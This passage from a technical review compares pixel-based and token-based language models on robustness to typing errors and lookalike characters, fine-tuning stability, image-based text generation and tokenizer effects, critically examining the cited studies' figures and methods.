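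These figures come from single runs, and the researchers altered both the fine-tuning text and the test text. BERT therefore failed even after fine-tuning on the lookalikes, probably because its tokenizer turned many of the altered words into the unknown token. Fine-tuning cannot recover words that never reach the network. The same design makes PIXEL's result less conclusive, since fine-tuning on the lookalikes may explain some of its success with imperfect ones.

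A newer test avoids this problem by fine-tuning only on clean text, though it uses typing errors rather than lookalikes. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned PIXEL, BERT and several other models on 24,000 examples each from SST-2 and MNLI. They then altered the test questions at rates of 5% to 40%, using a program that imitates common typing mistakes, and gave all the models the same altered text.

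At the 40% rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 23.7% on MNLI. PIXEL lost only 3.5% and 7.2%. The accuracy scores themselves, in percent, give a less one-sided picture:

| Test | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| SST-2 | PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
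| MNLI | BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |

PIXEL overtook BERT only once, on SST-2 at the highest rate. On MNLI it nearly matched BERT. RoBERTa, which uses subword tokens but had much more pretraining than BERT, outperformed both throughout, so it would still be the best choice of the three for text full of typing errors.

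Relative losses can also make a weak model look robust, because accuracy that is already near chance has little room to fall. A tiny version of PIXEL scored 36.4% on clean MNLI questions and 36.0% at the highest rate, but guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. PIXEL still has an advantage over BERT when only accuracy above chance is counted. BERT lost about 44% of that accuracy on SST-2 and 42% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost about 8% and 15%.

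The small training sets probably put PIXEL at a disadvantage on MNLI. Rust and colleagues' PIXEL, trained on the full set of about 393,000 examples, was six points behind BERT on clean text, compared with 14 points here. If both models kept the relative losses that Tang and colleagues measured, PIXEL trained on the full set would be about eight points ahead of BERT at the 40% rate. This is a rough extrapolation that Tang and colleagues didn't test.

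The similarity argument explains little of PIXEL's resistance to typing errors, because replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard can change most of its pixels. Tang and colleagues point instead to input length. At the 40% rate, BERT's sequences grew by 29.8% on SST-2 and 29.1% on MNLI as familiar words broke into fragments, while PIXEL's number of patches fell by about 1%. They also suggest that PIXEL can still connect the altered shapes with useful information about the words.

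An added or missing letter does shift the text after it, though, and with PIXEL's original renderer that changes all the later patches. PIXEL may tolerate this because its pretraining showed it the same words in many positions, in which case the redundancy that Lotz and colleagues removed had some use. Tang and colleagues' results give this idea little support. A 22-million-parameter model with two characters per patch lost 4.1 points on SST-2 and 4.6 on MNLI, close to PIXEL's 3.0 and 4.4. However, its clean accuracy on SST-2 was only 77.9%, so the comparison is loose.

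### The cost of fine-tuning

All these robustness figures describe models that had learned their task, which PIXEL often fails to do. Rust and colleagues had noticed that some of their runs on sentiment and inference failed, depending on the random starting values. To measure how often this happens, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 24,000 MNLI examples, ten times at each of six learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights). They counted a run as successful if, in the tenth pass through the data, the model's accuracy on its training examples exceeded 50% and its training error was below a fixed limit.

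| Learning rate | Successful BERT runs | Successful PIXEL runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.000005 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.00004 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.00005 | 10 | 0 |

BERT succeeded in all 60 runs and PIXEL in 33. PIXEL did best at a rate of 0.00004, but all its runs failed at the next higher rate. Its average accuracy on new questions fell from 61.4% to 36.4% between those two rates, while BERT's stayed at about 77%. A developer who reused a setting that works for BERT could easily conclude that PIXEL can't do the task.

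PIXEL also improves late in training. In one run, its accuracy stayed between 33% and 38% for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to 55.7% by epoch 15 and 62.2% by epoch 25. In a separate comparison that allowed more training time, seven of ten PIXEL runs succeeded. Those seven reached their best accuracy at a median of 21 epochs, compared with 3 for BERT with the same random seeds.

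The ratio of 21 to 3 exaggerates the difference, because the two models had different training settings. PIXEL updated its weights once every 128 examples and BERT once every 32. With 24,000 examples, PIXEL made about 188 updates per epoch and BERT 750, so the medians correspond to roughly 3,900 and 2,250 updates. PIXEL's learning rate was also half of BERT's. But PIXEL was slower even with identical settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, all ten BERT runs first met the success criterion in epoch 2, and PIXEL's eight successful runs first met it between epochs 4 and 7.

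More labelled examples help PIXEL more than they help BERT. Tang and colleagues kept the number of updates at 15,000 and varied only the number of different training examples. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 SST-2 examples raised BERT's accuracy by 2.0 points and PIXEL's by 12.0. Going from 8,000 to 24,000 MNLI examples added 3.8 points for BERT and 6.2 for PIXEL. Even with 24,000 SST-2 examples, two of ten PIXEL runs reached only about 68%, while the other eight scored between 85.7% and 88.0%. All ten had learned their training examples almost perfectly, so the two bad runs would have gone unnoticed without a test on new text.

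One possible reason is that pretraining leaves PIXEL with less usable information about language. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained models on SST-2 in three ways: from random starting values, with the pretrained encoder frozen so that only a simple classifier could learn, and with everything trainable. The results are accuracy in percent:

| Model | Random start | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
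|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.8 | 86.1 | 92.3 |
| PIXEL | 54.0 | 66.7 | 85.9 |

Compared with keeping the encoder frozen, full fine-tuning raised PIXEL's score by 19.2 points and BERT's by 6.2. The figures come from one random seed, and the training settings differed between the models, so small differences mean little.

The first column suggests that pretraining isn't the whole explanation. Without any pretraining, the token model learned a good deal about sentiment from 24,000 labelled sentences, while the pixel model did little better than chance. A token model receives the same token number each time "wonderful" occurs, whereas a pixel model has to learn that the images show the same word.

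PIXEL's internal representations fit that account. In *Pixology*, Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024) took the vectors from each of PIXEL's 12 layers and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover facts about the sentence from them. If a probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, though the model doesn't necessarily use it. They also probed BERT and ViT-MAE, the model trained on photographs.

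In its lowest layers, PIXEL did about as well as ViT-MAE, so these layers seemed to use little more than the text's appearance. A probe for identifying which of 1,000 words occurred in the sentence grew more accurate in successive layers up to layer 7, whereas BERT has this information from the start. Probes for grammatical structure did best at layer 9, later than in BERT. On two tests that require a deeper grasp of meaning, PIXEL was well behind BERT in every layer. Tatariya and colleagues conclude that PIXEL uses much of its capacity to recover what a subword model receives with its input. They suggest that more layers might help, but didn't test this.

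PIXEL's upper layers also kept much more information than BERT's about how often particular letters occur. This may help PIXEL recognise misspelled words, although the study didn't test altered text.

However, probing a pretrained model doesn't reliably predict how well it will do after fine-tuning. The version with two characters per patch did worse than the original PIXEL on the probes, even though Lotz and colleagues had found it better at actual tasks. When Tatariya and colleagues probed fine-tuned versions of both, the two-character model did better. Fine-tuning had greatly improved its vectors, while the original's had stayed about the same or lost some information.

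Tang and colleagues found that training PIXEL on another task first can make it more dependable. They picked two random seeds with which PIXEL had repeatedly failed on MNLI and ran each seed five times from each of three starting points. The original encoder succeeded in 1 of 10 runs. An encoder fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases succeeded in all 10, and one fine-tuned to sort Bible verses by topic succeeded in 9, even though it had been fine-tuned on only 860 labelled examples. Neither task teaches the kind of inference that MNLI requires, and the researchers discarded the old task heads, so the benefit must have come from changes to the encoder. Because the researchers chose seeds known to fail, the results don't show how much this would help in general, but they suggest that a little supervised training can make up for some of what the encoder doesn't learn from reconstructing pixels.

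## Models that generate text as images

PIXEL can fill gaps in an image of text, but its predictions are too blurred to use for generating text. A model that generates text as images has to draw each new patch clearly enough to be read, add it to the text, and continue from there.

Token models avoid this problem by picking an entry from their vocabulary. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, the model writes one or the other, spelled correctly. A pixel model has no vocabulary to pick from. A black-and-white patch of 8 × 8 pixels can take 2⁶⁴ forms, far too many for an output layer to score, so the models described here predict each pixel separately.

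### How separate pixels produce a blur

The miniature letters of the previous section show what goes wrong. Suppose that the text so far makes l and o equally likely as the next letter. Each group of three digits below is a row of pixels, without the blank bottom row:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| o | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| Best prediction | ½ 1 ½ | ½ ½ ½ | ½ 1 ½ |

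The two letters match in only two of these nine pixels. Each of the other seven is black in one letter and white in the other, so the best prediction for it is ½, as it was for PIXEL. If a program sets each of these seven pixels by coin toss, it can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns. Only two of those are the intended letters, so the chance of producing one of them is 1 in 64.

A program can also round, drawing in black every pixel with a probability above ½. This works with two candidates. If o has a probability of 0.6, the pixels that belong only to o get 0.6 and those that belong only to l get 0.4, so rounding gives an o. With three candidates it can fail. Suppose l, o and x (101 010 101) each have a probability of one third. Rounding then keeps the pixels that at least two of them share, which gives 111 010 111. This looks like a capital I with serifs, which wasn't among the candidates.

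Real text often has many more possible continuations. The model also takes its own output as input when it generates the next patch, so one bad patch makes the following ones worse.

### PIXAR

Tai, Liao and colleagues (2024) built PIXAR, a 12-layer Transformer that both reads and writes text as pixels. Like GPT-2, it predicts what comes next from what came before. They trained it on the same English text as PIXEL, rendered in black and white at a height of only eight pixels. At each step, the model outputs two neighbouring 8 × 8 patches, which hold about three letters. It predicts a probability for each of the 128 pixels and rounds each one to black or white.

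In the first stage of training, PIXAR always receives the true preceding text and learns to predict the next pixels. This stage was enough for classification, where PIXAR averaged 74.0 on GLUE compared with PIXEL's 74.1, but the text it generated was often too noisy to read.

The second stage adds a discriminator, a copy of the model that learns to tell real patches from generated ones. It needs to see the real text before the patch. When the researchers tried discriminators that looked at single patches, the generator collapsed into producing a narrow range of outputs. The generator now minimises

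loss = pixel error + λ × (−log D)

where D is the probability that the discriminator gives to the patch being real. The weight λ adjusts automatically to keep the two parts in a set proportion. A blurred average of several words has a low pixel error, but it is easy to recognise as fake, so the second part pushes the model to settle on one word. The researchers stopped after only 200 training steps of this kind.

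To score the results, Tai and colleagues enlarged the generated image and gave it to two text-recognition programs. They counted an answer as correct if either program read the right word. They also measured readability, the share of outputs that began with a recognisable English word. The two tests were LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, and bAbI, in which it identifies where a person is after a few sentences such as "Mary went to the kitchen". All figures are percentages.

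| Model | LAMBADA | Readable | bAbI | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXAR, first stage | 5.7 | 54.8 | 11.1 | 63.2 |
| PIXAR, second stage | 13.8 | 82.2 | 19.6 | 77.0 |
| GPT-2 | 17.1 | – | 26.8 | – |

Clearer drawing explains only part of the gain, because the share of readable answers that were correct also rose, from about 10% to 17% on LAMBADA and from 18% to 25% on bAbI. These figures assume that every correct answer was also counted as readable. Some of the earlier mistakes may have been like the capital I above, which was readable but not a word to which the model had assigned a high probability.

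Tai and colleagues call PIXAR comparable to GPT-2, which is generous in the case of bAbI. The stories in the paper's examples use six places, so guessing randomly among them would score about 17%, not far below PIXAR's 19.6%. The answers are also single words, and Tai and colleagues say PIXAR still has trouble producing long, readable sentences.

PIXAR also had limited resistance to lookalike characters. The researchers replaced letters in the prompts with similar-looking characters that PIXAR's font could display. With 1% of letters replaced, PIXAR's LAMBADA score fell from 13.8 to 9.1, while GPT-2's fell from 17.1 to 15.0. PIXAR was ahead at 10%, but only by 4.4 to 2.4. On bAbI it first overtook GPT-2 at 20%, by 1.6 to 1.3, when both models scored too low to be useful.

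### MIXAR and reinforcement learning

*MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to eight languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Many Chinese characters are illegible at a height of eight pixels, so two of the three MIXAR models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The font grows with the patch, so each patch still holds about 1.6 Latin letters but has 1,024 pixels instead of 64. These two models have 116 million and 477 million parameters. The third has 113 million and keeps the 8 × 8 patches.

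All three models trained on 138 billion patches, as many as PIXAR, but only about an eighth of those patches were English. The researchers also trained MGPT-2, a token model with 124 million parameters and GPT-2's tokenizer, on the same text.

Adversarial training was hard to repeat. In early experiments, Hu and colleagues needed 44 runs to find one that didn't make the model worse. They replaced adversarial training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes freely and then receives a score for its text. This also lets the model practice continuing from its own output, which it can't do when it is given the true text at every step.

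The method is group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. From the start of a randomly chosen word, the model produces 8 or 16 different continuations of six patches each. Every continuation y gets a reward between 0 and 1:

r(y) = d × D(y) + (1 − d) × [0.7 × tile(y) + 0.3 × pix(y)]

D(y) is a discriminator's estimate that the patches are real, tile(y) is the fraction of patches that match the true continuation exactly, and pix(y) is the fraction of matching pixels. The weight d is 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes continuations with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

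Three invented continuations show how the parts work together when d is 0.5:

| Continuation | D | tile | pix | Reward | Relative to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right word, sharp | 0.8 | 6/6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | +1.18 |
| Wrong word, sharp | 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.85 | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| Blurred | 0.1 | 0/6 | 0.95 | 0.19 | −1.27 |

The blurred version matches more pixels than the wrong word does but gets a much lower reward. The model still predicts each pixel separately, so it can only avoid blends by moving the probabilities close to 0 or 1, in effect choosing a word before it draws. Two other loss terms keep the model close to its first-stage version. One penalises differences from that version's predictions, and the other is the earlier pixel error.

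The paper contradicts itself about whether the reward included a discriminator. In its list of settings, the discriminator accounts for at least half of the reward in all three models. But according to one appendix, every version with a discriminator made the 32 × 32 models worse, and the published results come from a reward without one.

The gains were large compared with the first stage. The LAMBADA figures below are averages over the five European languages.

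| Model | LAMBADA, before | LAMBADA, after | English bAbI, before | English bAbI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M, small patches | 6.0 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| 116M, large patches | 4.7 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| 477M, large patches | 7.2 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 34.6 |

With the best adversarial recipe the researchers found, the 113M model scored only 6.1 on LAMBADA and 7.8 on bAbI. Reinforcement learning clearly worked better, but in repeated rounds on the large-patch models, only about one run in five improved on the model it started from. The researchers kept the best versions and averaged their weights.

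MGPT-2 scored 18.2 on LAMBADA, higher than the largest MIXAR model, which has 477M parameters, about four times as many as MGPT-2. That MIXAR model did better on bAbI, where MGPT-2 scored 24.3 in this comparison. But MGPT-2 scored 38.0 on unaltered English bAbI questions in the same paper's attack test, so MIXAR's lead may come from a difference in prompts or scoring.

Chinese, Japanese and Korean remained very difficult. On translated bAbI questions, the 477M model scored 1.4, 11.0 and 1.0 respectively, below the 18.8 it would have scored by always naming the most common place. A Chinese patch holds a whole character, equivalent to about 1.8 GPT-2 tokens, while an English patch is equivalent to about 0.4. In Chinese, the model therefore has to generate much more text in each step and draw more complicated shapes.

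Scoring generated images can also be unreliable, because the model that reads them may work out the answer itself. Hu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model that accepts images, to read the output. When they showed it the whole prompt, weak models scored so high that the ranking of the two training stages reversed. In the final bAbI test, it saw only the generated part. For LAMBADA, it still saw a short stretch of the preceding text, so it could have guessed some answers. About a quarter of the 477M model's correct answers did not depend on Qwen's reading, because their pixels matched the true image exactly.

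### MIXAR and lookalike characters

The attack test used English prompts from LAMBADA and bAbI. A program replaced individual letters at random with lookalikes from the Unicode Consortium's list. MIXAR received the altered prompt as an image and the two token models received it as text. Each cell gives the accuracy on LAMBADA, then on bAbI, in percent:

| Attack ratio | GPT-2 (124M) | MGPT-2 (124M) | MIXAR (116M) | MIXAR (477M) |
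|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.6 / 41.4 | 26.2 / 38.0 | 9.2 / 16.6 | 13.4 / 34.6 |
| 0.01 | 30.0 / 43.2 | 24.6 / 36.2 | 9.0 / 17.0 | 12.6 / 34.6 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 / 35.8 | 15.6 / 24.2 | 8.8 / 15.0 | 13.2 / 23.8 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 / 23.0 | 7.2 / 14.0 | 7.6 / 13.2 | 9.6 / 18.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 / 8.0 | 2.2 / 4.2 | 4.8 / 11.2 | 7.4 / 11.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 4.0 / 8.4 | 4.4 / 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 6.4 | 2.6 / 3.6 |
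| 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.8 / 4.4 | 1.8 / 2.2 |

At a ratio of 0.1, the MIXAR models kept 54–83% of their clean accuracy, while the token models kept 26–56%. The ranges overlap because of bAbI, where GPT-2 kept 56% and the larger MIXAR model kept 54%. The difference is much clearer on LAMBADA, where the MIXAR models kept 72% and 83% and the token models kept 26% and 27%.

The token models start out ahead, and the curves cross at ratios between 0.05 and 0.2. At those ratios, 23% to 67% of five-letter words contain at least one replaced letter. The larger MIXAR passes both token models on LAMBADA before the ratio reaches 0.1, but it passes GPT-2 on bAbI only above 0.1. GPT-2 would still have been the better choice for text with only a few lookalikes.

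By the time MIXAR is ahead, all the models score low. At a ratio of 0.2 on bAbI, the larger MIXAR scored 11.4, GPT-2 8.0 and MGPT-2 4.2, all below the score expected from guessing randomly among six places. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test. If so, the difference between 11.4 and 8.0 has a standard error of about 1.9 points and could be partly chance. The larger MIXAR's lead over MGPT-2 is less likely to be due to chance.

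The choice of substitutes also favours MIXAR. Hu and colleagues used only characters that look nearly identical to the originals in their renderer's fonts. This is a reasonable way to keep the text readable for people, but it excludes the visibly odd characters that are hardest for a pixel model. The restriction doesn't help a token model, because a convincing lookalike changes its tokens as much as an unconvincing one.

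MIXAR lost a good deal of accuracy when characters were replaced with lookalikes, probably because the match was imperfect, since identical images would have led to identical output. In the paper's example of a fully altered passage, the lines break in different places, so some of the substitutes must be wider or narrower than the originals and shift the text after them. Using a larger model did not prevent the loss. At ratios of 0.1 and above, the 477M model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the 116M model on bAbI, and also on LAMBADA except at 0.2, where it kept slightly more. MIXAR's performance also drops sharply in an unseen font.

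### Models with both pixels and tokens

A model can avoid the difficulty of drawing text by keeping a tokenizer alongside the renderer. In *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared four versions of a 24-layer Transformer. PixelGPT was trained only on rendered text, TextGPT only on tokens, and MonoGPT on both, unpaired. DualGPT was also trained on pairs, each consisting of an image of a text followed by the same text as tokens.

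In the mixed models, patches and tokens share the main layers but have separate input and output layers. The tokens come from Llama 2's tokenizer. The pixel output layer is trained to minimise squared error, so its images should be blurry, like PIXEL's. Chai and colleagues didn't test how well any version generates text. They note that generated patches would need text recognition and leave this to later work.

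They did test understanding, using GLUE and XNLI, which is a version of the MNLI inference task in 15 languages. For XNLI, they fine-tuned the models on all 15 languages at once.

| Model | Input | GLUE | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGPT | tokens | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| MonoGPT | tokens | 75.4 | 61.9 |
| MonoGPT | pixels | 64.8 | 58.4 |
| DualGPT | tokens | 76.9 | 62.7 |
| DualGPT | pixels | 69.4 | 62.5 |

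The pairs mainly helped with image input, where DualGPT scored 4.6 points higher than MonoGPT on GLUE and 4.1 points higher on XNLI. With token input, DualGPT led the text-only model by 0.6 points or less, which could easily be noise. DualGPT also trained on more data than MonoGPT, so pairing may not account for all of the improvement. PixelGPT, which never trained on tokens, reached 74.2 on GLUE and 63.2 on XNLI after longer training, so mixing in tokens is not the only way to improve a pixel model's understanding.

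DualGPT can read an image and answer in tokens, which is practical because it doesn't have to draw the answer and then run text recognition on it. But answers produced this way depend on the tokenizer.

### When the tokenizer comes back

Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Rendering Bypass Tokenization?*, measured the effect on four Indonesian languages with their own scripts: Javanese, Balinese, Sundanese and Lampung. DualGPT received an image of text in the native script and had to write it in Latin letters. This task suits the question because the image contains all the information the model needs.

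The researchers compared Llama 2's tokenizer with one they made by converting Latin text into the native script, splitting it into the script's written units, and converting those units back into Latin letters. For example, "Jawa" ("Java") has two signs in Javanese script, one for ja and one for wa, so a tokenizer that follows the script would split the Latin spelling between "Ja" and "wa". Llama 2's tokenizer splits words according to letter sequences that are frequent in mostly English text.

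The main measure was chrF++, which compares an output with a correct reference. It counts how many sequences of one to six characters, and of one or two words, the two texts share. P is the average share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. The score is

chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives more weight to R. If the reference is "jawa" and the output is "java", they share three of four single letters, one of three pairs, and no longer sequence or whole word. Averaged over the five kinds of sequence that such a short text contains, P and R are both 0.22, so the score is about 22. One wrong letter can therefore cost a lot in a short text.

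The custom tokenizers did better in every language. The gains in the third column come from models trained on one language. The last two columns show scores after fine-tuning on two languages together, either Javanese with Balinese or Sundanese with Lampung.

| Language | Training examples | Gain in chrF++ | Llama 2's tokenizer | Custom tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 400,726 | 30.15 | 64.06 | 94.96 |
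| Balinese | 54,017 | 20.45 | 44.89 | 69.20 |
| Sundanese | 293,933 | 17.40 | 78.35 | 96.02 |
| Lampung | 945 | 1.8 | 2.95 | 9.67 |

Llama 2's tokenizer did worse than the custom tokenizers, despite being better by the usual measures. Its fertility was lower, averaging 46 tokens per Javanese training text compared with the custom tokenizer's 65, and it had no out-of-vocabulary text in the strict sense. The custom tokenizer for Balinese, which was borrowed from Javanese, couldn't represent 22% of the Balinese test material but still scored 24 points higher than Llama 2's. This agrees with Altıntaş and colleagues' finding that fertility didn't predict how well a tokenizer handled altered text.

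Susanto and colleagues conclude that a text tokenizer brings back the problem that rendering was supposed to solve. For this design, the evidence is good even though they trained each model only once, because the gaps in three of the languages are so large. However, the result concerns only the model's output, since both versions read the same images and differed only in the tokens they had to produce. Rendering removes the tokenizer from the input, and nothing in the experiment suggests otherwise.

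Transliteration also favours the custom tokenizer unusually strongly. If each token corresponds to one sign in the image, the task is close to looking up signs in a list, whereas Llama 2's tokens may begin or end in the middle of a sign. Translation and question answering can't be done this way, so the gain there could be much smaller. Even in transliteration, text with a high chrF++ score wasn't always usable. The Balinese output that scored 69.20 had a word error rate of 109%, so it needed more word corrections than the reference had words.

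The experiment didn't include a model that generates text as pixels. Such a model would have no output tokenizer to misalign, but given MIXAR's scores in Chinese and Korean, it might well have done worse for a different reason.

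## Models that read images and write tokens

Several other models, like DualGPT, read images and write tokens. They don't have to draw legible letters, but they still need a tokenizer to write, and this limited DualGPT in Susanto and colleagues' transliteration experiment.

### One picture per token

Yang and colleagues blame out-of-vocabulary text for the weakness of token models. They took a small LLaMA-type model and changed only its input layer. The tokenizer splits the text as usual, and a renderer then draws each token as its own grayscale image, 20 pixels high and 50 wide. The units are the 32,001 entries of the tokenizer's vocabulary, many of which are only parts of words, although the paper describes the method as one image per word.

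Because all the images are the same size, the renderer draws short tokens in large letters and long ones in small letters. An "a" can nearly fill its image, while each of the twelve letters in "constitution" has about four pixels of width.

The pixels of an image form a list of 1,000 numbers. One learned matrix, the linear projector, turns this list into a vector of 768 numbers, which replaces the row from the embedding table. The rest of the network is unchanged, including the output layer. If I(t) is the image of token t, the model predicts

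P(tᵢ₊₁ | I(t₀), …, I(tᵢ))

and learns from the same loss as any other token model.

Drawing every token anew during training would be slow, so the researchers drew the whole vocabulary once and stored the pictures in a table with 32,001 rows and 1,000 columns. The model looks up each picture by its token number. On ordinary text, the design therefore resembles a token model, because after training one could multiply every stored picture by the projector and use the resulting 32,001 vectors as a normal embedding table. Training can set all 24.6 million numbers in a normal table of this size independently, whereas here the projector's 768,000 weights determine every row, so tokens that look alike get similar vectors.

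The renderer can also draw strings that aren't in the table, and the argument for robustness depends on this. Suppose that noise turns the tokens t₁ … tₙ into t′₁ … t′ₘ. For a text model, this is a different sequence with a different probability. Yang and colleagues argue that the pictures still look similar, so

P(I(t₁), …, I(tₙ)) ≈ P(I(t′₁), …, I(t′ₘ))

They illustrate this by replacing eight letters in the proverb about an apple a day. The cosine similarity of the two versions, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, is 0.86 in the text and 0.89 in a caption. Both values are high, but they don't report how similar two unrelated sentences would be.

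### Results on altered English text

Yang and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary text model on the same English text as PIXAR. They then replaced characters in LAMBADA passages at random, using PIXAR's list of similar-looking characters, and measured perplexity per token:

| Attack ratio | Text model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 18,581 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 46,543 | 242 |
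| 0.3 | 63,840 | 311 |
| 0.4 | 73,288 | 393 |
| 0.5 | 79,457 | 485 |

The text model's perplexity grew by a factor of 295, and the pixel model's by a factor of 3.5. The pixel model's increase suggests that, as in the test of MIXAR, many of the substitutes didn't match the original letters exactly.

The first row is a fair comparison, because both models use the same tokenizer and predict the same tokens. Pictures halved the perplexity on clean text, which is surprising because there they give the network no information that the token numbers lack. The reason may be the short training, which lasted only 100,000 steps and took five hours on one graphics processor. PIXEL's training took about 300 times as many processor-hours. In a normal embedding table, training updates a row only when its token occurs, but every token helps to train the shared projector. If this explains the difference, longer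 training might remove it.

The researchers also tested sentiment classification on SST-2. They froze both models and trained only a classifier on the final layer's output. As the noise increased, the pixel model's accuracy fell by 0.3 and the text model's by 0.6. Recall, the share of positive reviews that a classifier finds, fell by 0.2 for the pixel model and 0.6 for the text model.

These accuracy figures are hard to make sense of. SST-2 has two labels that occur about equally often, so a classifier that can no longer use the text should score about 0.5, the same as guessing. A drop of 0.6 would leave the text model at 0.4 or lower even if it had started with a perfect score, and the paper doesn't explain why it did worse than guessing.

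### One word with two sets of boundaries

Yang and colleagues tested the pixel model on the assumption that noisy text keeps the clean text's token boundaries, although they acknowledge that noise would usually change the boundaries. The word "dаy", written with a Cyrillic а, shows how much this assumption matters.

| | Clean boundaries kept | Altered text tokenized again |
|---|---|---|
| Units | dаy | d, а, y |
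| Images | one, with three small letters | three, with one large letter each |
| Same input as for "day"? | yes, if the font draws а like a | no |

If the boundaries stay the same, the renderer draws "dаy" in one image. In a font that draws the two letters alike, this image is identical to the stored picture of "day", so the network receives the same vector for both.

In normal use, the tokenizer runs before the renderer and has no token for "dаy". It outputs d, а and y, and the renderer enlarges each letter to fill its own image. None of these three images looks like the small, complete word in the stored picture. The formula above obscures this problem. A person who saw all the images in a row might find the two versions similar, but the network receives n images for one and m for the other, and they no longer correspond.

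Rendering still helps here. The enlarged Cyrillic а looks like an enlarged Latin a, so the network receives "day" as if it were spelled out in ordinary letters. This removes the unfamiliar vector but leaves the word in fragments. If the tokenizer falls back on bytes, this benefit may be lost, because the bytes D0 and B0 have no glyphs of their own to render.

Token boundaries would often move, because even a low attack ratio changes many words, and a vocabulary learned from English text has very few tokens that mix alphabets. Tang and colleagues found that typing errors lengthen BERT's input, but this increase understates the effect on token boundaries, since a word can be split in different places and still have the same number of tokens.

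A tester can keep the original token boundaries because the clean text is available. A program that had only the altered text would almost have to recognise the word "day" to know that "dаy" is a single token, and it could then pass "day" to a text model. Cutting at spaces would help with whole words, but the vocabulary also contains word pieces, and no space separates "low" from "est" in "lowest". Yang and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

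### What the models had to predict

Perplexity also depends on which token counts as correct, and the paper doesn't say which tokens the models had to predict in noisy text. The pixel model almost certainly had to predict the clean tokens, because its output layer has an entry for "day" but none for "dаy". The text model may have had to predict either the clean or the altered tokens.

The choice matters even for a model that understands everything. Suppose that a model has read "An apple a" and gives "day" a probability of 1/2, so that its perplexity on this word is 2. Now a program replaces each letter with a probability of 10%, picking one of ten lookalikes at random, and happens to replace only the a. A model that knew this procedure perfectly could still give the resulting spelling a probability of only

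1/2 × 0.9 × (0.1 × 1/10) × 0.9 ≈ 0.004

The negative logarithm of this is 5.51. Averaged over the three tokens d, а and y, it gives a perplexity of exp(5.51/3), or about 6.3. So the perplexity triples only because no one can predict a random choice.

The text model's results are so bad that something of this kind probably happened. A model that gave all 32,001 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,001 on any text, and the text model did worse than that at attack ratios of 0.2 and above. This would make sense if it had to predict rare characters, which it had learned to give very low probabilities. It isn't proof, though, because attacked input can also make a model give very low probabilities to ordinary words.

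The factors of 295 and 3.5 reflect a different kind of input, boundaries known in advance and possibly different targets, so they don't measure how much more robust the pixel model is. The results do support the narrower claim that a network trained only on clean text can recognise many altered words by their shape if it is given the right boundaries. A fairer test would run the tokenizer on the altered text for both models and have both predict the same clean word. The LAMBADA tests of PIXAR and MIXAR come close to this, and in them the token models did better at low attack ratios.

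### Languages that neither model had learned

Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity on other languages, although both models had trained only on English. They used 100 English sentences and their translations from WMT24, a machine translation test set. The last two columns show how many times higher the perplexity was than in English.

| Language | Text model | Pixel model | Text, relative to English | Pixel, relative to English |
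|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 495 | 279 | 1 | 1 |
| German | 28,857 | 22,387 | 58 | 80 |
| French | 14,064 | 8,478 | 28 | 30 |
| Italian | 19,102 | 12,918 | 39 | 46 |
| Russian | 1,302,480 | 298,420 | 2,627 | 1,068 |
| Chinese | 424,341 | 7,606 | 856 | 27 |
| Japanese | 503,817 | 5,578 | 1,016 | 20 |
| Hindi | 228,299 | 6,920 | 461 | 25 |

The pixel model had the lower perplexity in every language. Relative to each model's English perplexity, however, the pixel model did worse than the text model in languages with the Latin alphabet and better in the others. Results were similar on translations of LAMBADA into German, Spanish, French and Italian. German perplexity, for example, was 121 times the English value for the pixel model and 75 times for the text model.

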